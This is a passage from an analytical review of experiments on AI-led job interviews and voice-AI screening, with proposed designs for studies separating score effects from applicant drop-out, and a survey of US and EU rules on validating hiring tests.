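In their first experiment, Aka and colleagues advertised jobs for front-end, quality assurance, machine learning and data engineers, and kept only the 1,108 applicants who finished the AI-led interview. Within each job, they randomly assigned each of these applicants to a recruiter who saw the résumé and a résumé score, or to one who also saw the AI's report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people. A hiring manager then interviewed each person and decided who passed. The manager had the résumé but not the report, and did not know how recruiters had chosen the candidate.

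The pass rate was 46% for candidates shortlisted with the report and 29% for those shortlisted from résumés alone. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could be from about 1 to 34 points. Drop-out cannot explain the difference, because everyone in the comparison had finished the interview. This is the best evidence so far that an AI interview gives recruiters useful information that the résumé does not.

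The recruiters clearly used the report. Compared with candidates chosen by recruiters without it, the people they chose had résumé scores 5.6 points lower on average but were about twice as likely to have at least a Mid-level grade in every skill (48% against 23%). Skilled candidates passed the final interview at about the same rate, near 54%, whichever group of recruiters had picked them, so the report helped by putting more of them on the shortlist.

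Aka and colleagues also give a larger estimate, 28.7 points, which adjusts for résumé score, job, age and gender. It compares finalists with equally good résumés, but recruiters who choose on skill grades accept somewhat weaker résumés. An employer would bear that loss in résumé quality, so the 17.5-point estimate is more relevant.

Low grades could also have warned recruiters about applicants who finished the AI interview but barely tried. The experiment has one rough measure of interest, whether shortlisted applicants attended the final interview. Thirty-two of the 140 did not, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Based on the published pass rates, about 79% of those chosen with the report attended, compared with 75% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign that the report mainly helped recruiters pick keener applicants, although someone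 can attend an interview and still care little about the job. Some of the gain may also come from recruiters using the report's cheating score to avoid cheats.

Differences between recruiters are a bigger worry. Each recruiter worked either with the report or without it throughout. The largest set any recruiter reviewed was 266 people, the size of the whole group without the report for the front-end job, so one recruiter may have drawn up each shortlist. If so, the experiment compared about eight recruiters, and a few good ones in the report group would make the report look better than it was. Random assignment of candidates does not remove this problem, and the standard error may not fully reflect it. The shift towards candidates with better skill grades suggests that the report did matter, but the size of the gain is less certain than the range of 1 to 34 points implies.

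### Requiring the interview from every applicant

In the second experiment, 8,957 randomly chosen applicants for a junior front-end job went straight to recruiters, who had their résumés and résumé scores. The other 25,536 had to take the AI interview first, and a quarter of them finished it. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each group for a final interview with a hiring manager who did not know which process each candidate had come through.

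Nineteen of the 35 finalists from the AI process passed (54%), seven more than the 12 of 35 from the ordinary process (34%). The gap of 20 points has a standard error of 11.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 43 points. When Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random, a gap at least this large came up about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics widens the gap to 26 points, and a result that large would come up by chance about 3% of the time.

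Recruiters in the AI group had the reports and also looked only at applicants who finished the interview, and the experiment had too few finalists to separate the effect of the reports from the effect of drop-out. Subtracting the 17.5 points from the first experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of the drop-out effect. The result, 2.5 points, is uncertain by about 28 points in either direction, and the experiments covered different jobs.

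Two results weakly suggest that applicants who finished the AI interview were not a better pool than applicants overall, though the numbers are small. When recruiters had only résumés, 29% of the finalists they chose from finishers in the first experiment passed the final interview, compared with 34% of those they chose from all applicants in the second. The published rates also imply that four of the AI group's 35 finalists missed the final interview, compared with two of the other 35, so finalists who had sat through a 40-minute AI interview were no more likely to turn up. At micro1, however, finishers had slightly higher new-job rates than non-finishers, which suggests the opposite.

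The AI group had nearly three times as many applicants for the same 35 places, and the best 35 people in a larger group tend to be better. In simulations by Aka and colleagues, this added 4.5 points to the pass rate if applicants' quality followed a bell curve, and nothing if it followed their actual résumé scores. The real advantage was probably small, because the recruiters considered only the roughly 6,400 who finished, fewer than the 8,957 people in the other group.

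The simulation also shows that the résumé score was a weak alternative to the AI interview. One applicant in eight had the maximum score of 98.75, so more than 1,100 people in the ordinary process tied for 35 places. An employer would probably gain less from adding an AI interview if its résumé score separates good applicants from very good ones, or if its recruiters have time to read the applications.

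The paper's two versions differ on what recruiters in the AI group received. In the July 2025 version, Aka and colleagues write that recruiters removed suspected cheats from the 286 people who had passed the AI interview, and that résumé scores played no part in the selection. In the revised version, recruiters received every applicant, along with the résumé scores and a label showing who had passed. An employer copying the process would rely on the software much more if a pass mark removed people automatically than if recruiters could ignore the label.

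Aka and colleagues think the interview helps mainly by checking claims on résumés. The job required React, JavaScript and CSS. About 21% of candidates who finished the interview got the lowest grade for at least one of these skills that they had listed, and 7.5% had listed all three and got the lowest grade for each. In an audit of 720 earlier micro1 candidates for various jobs, the share for at least one skill was almost the same, 21.6%. The lowest grade means that the candidate answered no question about the skill correctly. Many of these people had probably exaggerated, but someone who gave up halfway or misunderstood the software's questions would get the same grade. The outside expert who agreed with the software's grades judged the same interviews, so that agreement doesn't show which candidates had exaggerated.

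Ranking applicants who finished the interview by the AI's score instead of the résumé score favours people early in their careers. The third whose rank rose most had an average of 2.7 years of experience and a résumé score of 72.0, compared with 5.6 years and 97.6 for the third whose rank fell most. Some of this difference arises because applicants near the top of the résumé ranking have little room to rise. But an employer that adopts the AI's score can still expect younger and less experienced shortlists.

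### Predicting the final interview from past records

Aka and colleagues also used micro1's records of 4,372 people who took both an AI interview and a final human interview, for 183 jobs. They trained two models on half of the records to predict who would pass the final interview, and tested them on the other half. One model used the résumé score, the seniority and type of job, gender, country and the date of application. The other also used the number of skills the AI had graded at each level (Senior, Mid-level and Junior).

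They compared the models by AUC (area under the curve), the ranking measure that Alidaee and colleagues used for the Mexican employers. Here, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who passed above a randomly chosen person who failed, and random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Candidates | Number tested | Passed | AUC without the AI's grades | AUC with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
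| Past candidates, junior jobs | 497 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Past candidates, all other jobs | 1,686 | 31% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Finalists in the first experiment | 140 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.73 |

For junior jobs, the grades raised the AUC from slightly better than chance to a useful level. If the models' scores are normally distributed, this is equivalent to raising their correlation with passing from about 0.12 to about 0.33. The researchers conclude that AI interviews add most when résumés contain little information, and they advise employers to use them mainly for early-career and technical jobs.

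That advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Only about 50 of the 497 junior candidates passed, and the difference between the two gains, about 0.10, has a standard error of 0.045. The 0.78 for other jobs may also be a poor measure of how much résumés help. The model covers many jobs at once, and some hiring managers pass far more people than others, so the type of job and the date can predict who passes without distinguishing good applicants from poor ones. Such predictions don't help an employer fill a single vacancy.

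The records have two other weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. Everyone in them had already impressed a recruiter, usually with a good AI result, so the test does not directly cover the full range of applicants. A recruiter may also sometimes have passed on the AI's findings to the hiring manager, whose verdict would then partly repeat them. That could not happen in the first experiment, where the managers never saw the report. The grades raised the AUC by 0.09 in that experiment, about half the gain in the junior records, even though its jobs were also junior. This estimate is rough because it is based on 140 finalists, but it is probably less inflated.

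### A person or an AI asking the questions

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the call-centre company Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, the firm was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. A random draw sent 40,103 eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. The firm had already screened out online applicants whose forms gave too little detail, so some disengaged applicants were removed before the draw.

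The voice agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, shifts and past work. Applicants then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, marked the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe the groups as differing in who conducts the interview in *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, their entry in a public register of trials. No software scored anyone's answers, so a vendor that cites the experiment as evidence for automated scoring is misusing it.

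| For every 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

These differences are far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. In relative terms, the AI group received 12% more offers, 18% more of its members started the job, and 17% more were still employed after a month. More were still employed because more had started. According to the published counts, 82% of the people who started in each group were still there a month later. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that among people who accepted an offer and started, the AI group was 6% more likely to stay, but the paper's figure covers everyone who accepted, including people who never turned up.

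About 73% of people in the AI group who accepted an offer started the job, compared with 69% in the human group. In this industry, many people accept an offer and then don't show up, or fail the client's checks. Perhaps people who had fully discussed the shifts and the commute were less likely to accept a job they could not do.

Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* in November 2026 that the retention advantage lasts up to four months. The 2026 version of the paper adds performance data, and Jabarian and Henkel report no decline in productivity. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, only some of the hires had performance records, and each of the three measures covered a different set of workers and months. The researchers found no statistically significant or economically meaningful difference within those sets.

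Equal average retention is reassuring, but it does not show that the AI group's extra hires were as good as the others. About 15% of the people who started in the AI group are extra, meaning they would not have been hired at the human group's rate. If only 70% of them stayed a month, compared with 82% of the rest, retention among everyone who started in the AI group would fall by just 1.8 points, and with samples of this size a gap that small could easily be chance.

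Test results do not explain why recruiters made more offers to applicants in the AI group. Analytical scores were about the same in both groups, and English scores were slightly lower in the AI group. Jabarian and Henkel think that the AI collects better information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and half of them covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, while the AI did so in about 7%. An applicant whom a recruiter would have cut off after two minutes could therefore go on to the test. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency, because the quality of the interview no longer depends on who conducts it.

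The experiment also cannot rule out that recruiters mark recordings more gently than their own conversations. Recruiters who led an interview judged it themselves, whereas they judged AI interviews from recordings. They gave the AI group higher marks, 2.01 on average compared with 1.90, entirely because they gave more 2s and fewer 1s. Favouritism towards AI is a less likely explanation, since 48% of the firm's recruiters expected worse retention after AI interviews and only 13% expected better. An extra group in which recruiters judged recordings of one another's interviews would have shown whether the AI or the recording led to the higher marks.

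Recruiters trusted interviews less when an AI had led them. When recruiters led the interviews, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9.1-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, compared with 4.4 points when an AI led them. Recruiters relied more on the English test after AI interviews. If recruiters discount AI interviews, employers may not get their full benefit.

Nearly four in five of the applicants who could choose took the AI, perhaps partly because the voice agent called anyone who had not chosen in time and explained how it worked before asking. Those who chose the AI scored lower than those who chose a person on both the English test (3.14 compared with 3.37 out of 6) and the analytical test (47.5 compared with 49.8 out of 100). An employer that offers a choice and then compares hires from the two formats would therefore be comparing different kinds of people,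 just as it would if it compared applicants who finished the interview with those who didn't.

The AI did not speed up hiring either. Among people who applied remotely and started work, the median time from first contact to an offer decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The voice agent reached people sooner, but recruiters took longer to start reviewing its interviews. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 days with a recruiter.

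### From passes and offers to better hires

A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean better hires. In both micro1 experiments, finalists in the two groups had to pass the same final interview. To find ten people who pass, an employer would need about 35 final interviews working from résumés and about 22 with the AI's report. The report saves hiring managers time, but the ten people hired could be equally good either way. They would be better only if the report also brought in people who pass by a wider margin, and the experiments can't show that because they recorded only whether finalists passed and did not follow up the people hired.

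The time savings are uncertain too. Aka and colleagues calculate that the second experiment's process cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, a saving worth about $4,300. They did not time the recruiters but assumed that recruiters review 200 applications at a time until they have filled 35 interview slots, and that the pass rate rises from 34% to 54%. If the true gain in the pass rate is close to zero, which is consistent with the data, most of the saving disappears.

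Some of the 17.5 points may also reflect interview skill, which helps applicants in both the AI interview and the final one, though the hiring managers' expertise in the work makes this less of a concern. Job offers in the call-centre experiment are an even weaker outcome, because the recruiters who made them had just read or heard the interview being tested. Starting the job and staying in it don't have this problem.

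All three experiments hired for junior technical or entry-level service jobs. Aka and colleagues consider their results the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve and expect less for senior roles. Jabarian likewise thinks current voice AI suits high-volume, structured jobs. In call centres, the interview is a sample of the work because the job consists of talking to strangers on the phone. The results may therefore not carry over to jobs that involve little talking.

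The two micro1 employees who co-wrote the paper could not influence the hiring managers' verdicts, because the managers did not know which group a candidate came from. But micro1 supplied the software, the recruiters and the résumé score that the AI was compared with, and a weak résumé score would make the AI look better. PSG provided the data for the call-centre experiment but had no say in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG, with the title Chief AI Economist, and renewed a five-year research partnership with it. Neither company's involvement is a reason to dismiss the results, but an experiment at a firm with no commercial interest in the outcome would be stronger evidence than another one from either company.

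## How to design a study that separates the score from self-selection

None of the three hiring experiments compared automated scores with later job performance. In the one that randomized whether applicants had to take an interview, drop-out and the AI's report changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An employer that wants to know why its hires improved therefore has to run its own study or ask a vendor to run one. The table lists the main designs, from weakest to strongest.

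| Design | Measures the completion effect? | Measures the score effect? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score current staff | No | Poorly | Staff have little reason to try |
| Score applicants but seal the scores | No | Yes, among the people hired | Leaves out non-finishers |
| Compare people just above and below a cut-off | No | Barely | People below the cut-off rarely have job outcomes |
| Show recruiters the score at random | No | Yes, as recruiters use it | Leaves out non-finishers |
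| Three-arm trial | Yes | Yes | Takes thousands of hires |

### Testing staff and sealing scores

Testing current staff takes only a few weeks, because managers have already rated them. But staff have nothing to gain from a good answer, the employer has already screened out many poor performers, and nobody drops out for the reasons applicants do. A staff study is more useful for catching faults, such as poor transcription of some accents, before any applicant sees the tool. In its brief on the mock-interview study by Hickman and colleagues, SIOP asks for research on people competing for real openings.

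To separate the score from self-selection, an employer can run a sealed-score study. Applicants take the interview and the software scores it, but nobody who hires, trains or rates them sees a score until the performance ratings are in. The employer hires as it did before, and the vendor sends the scores to someone outside the hiring team, who opens them on a date set in advance. Because the scores play no part in hiring, the correlation between scores and performance ratings needs little correction for range restriction. Supervisors also can't favour high scorers, because they don't know the scores when they rate performance.

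The Mexican platform that Alidaee and colleagues studied does something close to this with every new client, so employers will evidently accept the delay. But the workers answered the questionnaire after the client had chosen them through its usual process, so they had less at stake than applicants do. A sealed-score study should test people while they are still applying.

The study can't measure the completion effect, because everyone with a score finished the interview. The employer also has to hire without the score for about a year, which is a loss if the score does predict job performance.

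### Using a cut-off or a random draw

Suppose an employer advances everyone who scores 67 or more. Applicants who score 66 and 67 are nearly the same, so a sudden jump in a later outcome at 67 must come from advancing, not from a difference in ability. Comparing them is a good way to measure what advancing does for an applicant, but a poor test of whether the score predicts performance, because their scores hardly differ and most applicants below the cutoff never get the job.

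If an employer hires people from both sides of a score cutoff, comparing their job performance can answer a narrower question. In HireVue's sample workflow, applicants in the top tier advance automatically, and recruiters watch the recordings of those in the middle tier. If hires from just below the top-tier cutoff do better at work than hires from just above it, watching the recordings improves on using the score alone.

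The comparison also needs a large sample, because whether someone passed is closely related to their score. The correlation is about 0.80 if scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is at the median. Separating the two then takes 1/(1 − 0.80²), or about 2.75 times as many people as a study that decides at random who passes. The employer should also check whether unusually many people score just above the cut-off, which would suggest that retakes or recruiters had moved them there.

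Showing recruiters the score at random, as in the first micro1 experiment, measures what the score adds to the résumé among people who have all finished. Aka and colleagues point out that their estimate combines what the report contains with how recruiters respond to it, so the same report could have a smaller effect where recruiters ignore it. Their experiment also suggests several improvements:

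- Each recruiter should work on some vacancies with the score and some without, in random order, so that a few good recruiters can't produce the result.
- Applicants with similar résumé scores should form pairs, with a random draw deciding whose score the recruiter sees. In micro1's machine-learning group, which had only 108 people, chance gave the recruiters with the report applicants with lower grades on most skills.
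- The employer should follow everyone it interviews, including replacements. When a finalist didn't attend, micro1 invited someone else, and the researchers couldn't track those replacements.
- The study should continue after the final interview, until the people hired have done the job for some months.

### A trial with three arms

None of the studies covered so far separates the completion effect from the score effect on job performance. The three-arm trial described here combines parts of existing experiments, but nobody appears to have run it as a whole. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to an interview or to none, as did the second micro1 experiment. The first micro1 experiment withheld the report from some recruiters. The call-centre experiment in the Philippines followed people after they started work.

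1. Choose one job with many vacancies, and get the vendor to agree not to change the software during hiring.
2. Randomly assign each person to an arm when they apply. Give every arm the same number of applicants per vacancy, and count repeat applications as one person.
3. In arm A, ask for no interview. Recruiters hire on the résumé.
4. In arm B, require the interview, but seal the scores and the recordings. Recruiters hire from the finishers on the résumé, in the same way as in arm A.
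5. In arm C, send the same invitation as in arm B. Recruiters hire from the finishers using the résumé and the score, combined by a rule written down in advance.
6. If the employer also holds a final interview with a person, hold the same one in every arm, with interviewers who don't know the applicant's arm or score.
7. Have the same supervisors manage and rate hires from all three arms without knowing who came from which, and record who is still there after a year.

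The completion effect is arm B's outcome minus arm A's, and the score effect is arm C's minus arm B's. If 55% of arm A's hires stay a year, compared with 58% of arm B's and 60% of arm C's, then self-selection raised one-year retention by 3 percentage points and the score raised it by another 2.

Arm B's hires can perform worse than arm A's even if finishers are slightly better workers than non-finishers, because arm B's recruiters have fewer people to choose from. Suppose each arm has 1,000 applicants for 100 vacancies and 40% of those invited finish the interview. Arm A hires the top 10% of its 1,000 applicants by résumé score, and arm B hires the top 25% of its 400 finishers. If the résumé score has a validity of 0.25, arm A's hires will perform 0.44 standard deviations better than the average applicant, while arm B's will perform 0.32 better than the average finisher. Finishers would have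 to outperform non-finishers by about 0.20 standard deviations for the two arms' hires to perform equally well.

The trial correctly counts this loss as part of the completion effect, because an employer that requires the interview will have the same loss. For the same reason, the arms need equal numbers of applicants per vacancy, which the second micro1 experiment did not have.

#### Paying some applicants to finish

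Applicants in an optional fourth arm get the same invitation as those in arm B, plus an offer of, say, $20 for completing the interview. Recruiters use résumés to hire from those who finish, without seeing the interview scores. Some of the extra finishers will be disengaged applicants, and others will be good applicants who would otherwise have decided that a small chance of a job wasn't worth an evening's work.

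If hires from the paid arm perform as well as those from arm B, refusing to record an unpaid interview is a poor predictor of job performance. If they perform worse, the unpaid interview was keeping out weaker workers. Paying people to apply improved the applicant pool in Addis Ababa, where job seekers heard about the money before deciding whether to apply. In this study, the employer should offer payment only after someone has applied, so that the offer doesn't change who applies.

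The paid arm also supplies sealed scores for people who would normally have dropped out, so the employer can check whether the score still predicts performance in a pool that includes less motivated people. Payment could attract applicants who rush through for the money, but paying only for answers long enough to score would limit that. If 70% of 15,000 applicants finished, paying them $20 each would cost $210,000, so most employers would want to make this arm smaller than the others.

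### How many hires a study needs

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. To compare two arms in which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of hires stay a year, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

hires. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5% level, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 larger for that to happen 80% of the time.

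| Effect to detect | Hires needed |
|---|---|
| 60% against 55% staying a year | about 1,500 in each arm |
| 62% against 60% staying a year | about 9,300 in each arm |
| A correlation of 0.10 between score and performance | about 780 in total |
| A correlation of 0.20 between score and performance | about 190 in total |

These are numbers of hires, not applicants. If one in ten applicants is hired, a study with 1,500 hires in each of three arms would need 45,000 applicants. The two main groups in the call-centre experiment had 53,660 applications, and about 3,400 people started work.

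In the example with 55%, 58% and 60%, 1,500 hires per arm would probably be enough to show that arm C beats arm A, but might not be enough to show whether the gain came from completion or from the score. Detecting the 3-point completion effect would take about 4,300 hires per arm, and detecting the 2-point score effect would take about 9,500.

Measuring the score effect with a correlation takes far fewer hires than comparing arms B and C. For example, a score might have a validity of 0.20 and be unrelated to the résumé score, which has a validity of 0.25. If an employer hires the best quarter of finishers, adding that score to the résumé raises the hires' performance by about 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting this difference between the arms would take about 1,850 hires in each, even with a graded measure of performance. Detecting the correlation of 0.20 among arm B's hires would take about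 190.

The trial needs so many more people because arms B and C would hire many similar people, so their averages would barely differ. A correlation uses every difference in score among the hires. It assumes a roughly straight-line relationship between score and performance, and it can't show how recruiters would use the score. But an employer that can include 1,000 hires in a study would learn more about the score by sealing it for all of them than by dividing them between arms B and C.

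An employer that seals a useful score for a year gives up the same 0.09 standard deviations of performance per hire. That seems a reasonable loss to accept in order to learn whether to pay for the score in later years.

### What a smaller employer can do

An employer that hires 40 people a year would need nearly five years of sealed scores to detect a correlation of 0.20, and by then the vendor would have replaced the software. The employer has three better options.

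An employer with too few hires can share a study with other employers. Eight firms with 100 hires each would together have enough people to detect a correlation of 0.10. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), for decades the US government's main text on hiring tests, included a section encouraging such cooperative studies. Their technical standards (29 CFR 1607.14) also let employers group jobs that involve substantially the same major tasks. Vendors are well placed to organise these studies because they already have many clients hiring for similar jobs.

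A study of several firms should use the same version of the score at each one, calculate the correlation within each firm, and then average the results. Merging everyone's data can create a correlation that exists at none of the firms. One of the Mexican employers kept 66% of its hires beyond 90 days, and another kept 36%. If the first also attracted applicants with higher scores, scores would correlate with staying in the merged data even if they predicted nothing at either firm.

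A pooled study can show that a score works on average without showing that it works for a particular member firm. When Alidaee and colleagues ranked the same 172,242 applications with each firm's model, the rankings from different firms were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. The people one firm's model ranked highest were, on average, in the middle of another's list. Each model learned from its own firm's staff, so this concern applies less to a general interview score. But real differences between firms would be hard to detect with 100 hires per firm, because a correlation of 0.25 at one firm and 0 at another could easily be chance.

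The second option measures both effects in a single group. The employer invites every applicant to the interview, then hires based on résumés without knowing who finished. It then compares the hires who finished with those who didn't, and checks whether scores predict performance among those who finished. If the completion effect is 5 points and 40% of applicants finish, finishers are about 8 points more likely to stay than non-finishers. Detecting that gap takes about 1,150 hires, compared with about 3,000 for arms A and B together.

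Recruiters in the second micro1 experiment ignored non-finishers, so someone other than the recruiters has to remove any sign of who finished. Many non-finishers will have lost interest and will turn down an offer, and those who accept will be the keener ones. The comparison may therefore understate how much non-finishers differ from finishers, but it covers the non-finishers an employer could have hired.

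The third option is to get evidence from the vendor instead of running a study. A small employer can ask for a sealed-score study in the same job that reports the uncorrected correlation, the number of applicants from whom the hires were chosen, and the share of invited applicants who finished the interview. If the vendor has no such study, the employer can treat the score as unproven and measure its own drop-out, which requires data only on applicants.

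### Fixing the analysis in advance

The analysis plan should name one main outcome before the first invitation goes out, because an employer that tests five unrelated outcomes has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result even if the tool does nothing. The employer should lodge the plan somewhere it can't quietly change it, such as a public register of trials. Whether a hire stays a year is a sensible main outcome because payroll records it for everyone hired, and supervisor ratings can be a second outcome. The plan should also fix the end date, since checking the results every month and stopping at the first good one makes a false positive much more likely.

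The study plan needs to specify, before anyone sees the results, how to count people who drop out late. In the first micro1 experiment, the gain from the report was 17.5 percentage points when Aka and colleagues counted finalists who missed the final interview as failures, and 20.4 when they left them out. Both methods are defensible, but an employer that chooses between them after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one with the larger gain. In the three-arm trial, the safest rule is to report results per vacancy as well as per hire, so that a vacancy counts as a failure if the person who accepted it never showed up.

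#### Effort and answer length

The score effect in the trial includes any gain from rejecting applicants who finished the interview but barely tried. The employer should therefore run the effort checks, including the comparison with a simple word count, on arm B's sealed scores and write the exclusion rules into the plan.

#### Results for different groups

The study should report completion and hiring rates by sex, race, age and disability where the employer may lawfully collect that information. Differences in drop-out are easy to study because they require data only on applicants. About 1,500 invited women and 1,500 invited men are enough to detect a gap of 5 percentage points, the size that Avery and colleagues found. Differences in validity are much harder to detect. A study needs about 1,500 hires in each group to distinguish a correlation of 0.20 in one from 0.10 in the other, so an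 employer that reports no difference has usually had too few hires to detect one.

A study's results can depend on whether it starts with everyone invited to interview or only with those who finish. Suppose an employer invites 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 370 women and 430 men finish the interview, and the employer advances 46% of the women who finish and 50% of the men. Women's advancement rate is 92% of men's among finishers, but 79% among everyone invited. Only the second figure includes the effect of requiring an interview.

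#### When the vendor changes the software

A study applies only to the version of the software it tested. If the employer keeps the recordings or transcripts of the people it hired, the vendor can rescore them after each update, and the employer can correlate the new scores with the performance data it already has. This takes days instead of another year. Rescoring works only when the scoring changes, because new questions, or an AI interviewer that asks different follow-ups, would have produced different answers. The employer should also keep hiring a small random share of applicants without using their scores, because once the score decides who gets hired, the employer will get no new data on low scorers.

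### Treating applicants fairly during a trial

Arm B asks people to record an interview that no recruiter will use. If the arm hires 1,500 people, a quarter of those who finish, 6,000 people spend about 15 minutes each, or 1,500 hours in total. The employer can pay them a small sum after they finish, without announcing it beforehand, so the payment doesn't affect who drops out. After hiring for the trial closes, it can also look at the scores of the people it rejected and contact the high scorers about later vacancies. Supervisors never see those scores, so this doesn't harm the study.

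Disclosure is harder because the invitation has to be the same in arms B and C. If applicants in arm B learn that their answers won't count, more of them will leave or stop trying, and the comparison will fail. But it would be dishonest to tell them that the score will decide. The employer can truthfully tell both arms that it is testing its hiring process, that software may score their answers, and that a person will make the decision, which the score may or may not affect. The invitation should also explain how the scoring works, which reduced exaggeration in the experiment by Lakhiwal and colleagues.

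Some applicants can't take a spoken interview on equal terms, for instance because they are deaf or have a stammer. The employer should offer them another format in every arm of the study and count them separately, not as non-finishers. If the employer has a university partner, the partner's ethics board can review the plan. Otherwise, someone outside the project should at least read it from an applicant's point of view.

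### What US law requires

Until December 2026, the Uniform Guidelines were the closest thing in US law to a rule about validation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted them with three other agencies in 1978. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has approved a final rule withdrawing them. The vote was 2–1 on 8 December, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

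The Guidelines called for evidence of validity only when an employer's whole selection process had an adverse impact, meaning that it selected some racial, ethnic or sex group at a substantially lower rate than another. The usual measure was the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. When the whole process had an adverse impact, the Code of Federal Regulations called for evidence on each component that also had one.

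Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (1978), employers could choose among three kinds of evidence: a criterion-related study, which correlates scores with job outcomes; a content study, which shows that the test samples the work; or a construct study, which shows that the test measures a trait the job needs. Employers also decided how many people a criterion-related study needed.

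A criterion-related study goes beyond the completion effect, because everyone in it has a score. But an employer could choose a content study instead and never look at job outcomes. The Guidelines also did not require the employer to separate skill from effort or to show that a score improves on the résumé. People who left partway through mostly did not count in adverse impact calculations, because under the agencies' official 1979 questions and answers on the Guidelines, someone who voluntarily withdraws is no longer an applicant. A requirement that disproportionately discouraged one group might still need justifying under the same document. In the example above, most employers would have reported 92% rather than 79%.

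The law behind the Guidelines is still in place. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows claims of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of such a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
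2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In its 9 June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the US government on the law, interpreted the second step very favorably to employers. It presumed that hiring tests are job-related and held that only irrational or arbitrary practices could create liability. It also called the EEOC's rules on validation studies unlawful. Under this interpretation, an employer would hardly ever need to show that an interview score predicts anything.

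Courts do not have to agree with the DOJ opinion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex.

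The three-arm trial most closely matches the third step of the legal test. If women drop out of the interview more often than men and arm A's hires do as well as arm C's, the employer has documented that hiring on the résumé is an equally effective alternative. A lawyer might therefore advise against running the trial. But an employer that stops using a tool after such a result is in a much better position than one that keeps using it, and a trial in which the score clearly helps is strong evidence that the practice serves the business.

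### Other laws and professional standards

State, local and European rules focus on notice and bias. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools and advance notice to applicants. For a tool that produces scores, the audit compares how often each demographic group scores above the median, so it leaves out applicants who never finished the interview. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants that AI may analyse their video, explain how it works and get their consent. Applicants can also ask for their videos to be deleted, so an employer that plans to rescore old recordings will lose some of them.

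The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so providers must declare how accurate it is and by what measure. A vendor that trains its software to imitate raters could presumably report how often it agrees with raters instead of how well its scores predict job performance.

SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) are a more demanding professional standard, though they have no legal force. They apply whether or not a test harms any group. Under them, researchers should consider whether current employees are as motivated as applicants, check the quality of the outcome measure, and report correlations both before and after corrections. A psychologist who followed them would probably notice the effort problem in a staff study. But a vendor can meet them without studying applicants at the employer buying the tool, because evidence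 from a test's content or from studies elsewhere also counts.

None of these laws or standards requires an employer to compare finishers with non-finishers, or to show that a scored interview works better than an unscored one. A buyer can ask for this evidence in the contract, for example by making part of the fee depend on a sealed-score study or by requiring the vendor to supply start and completion records for everyone invited.
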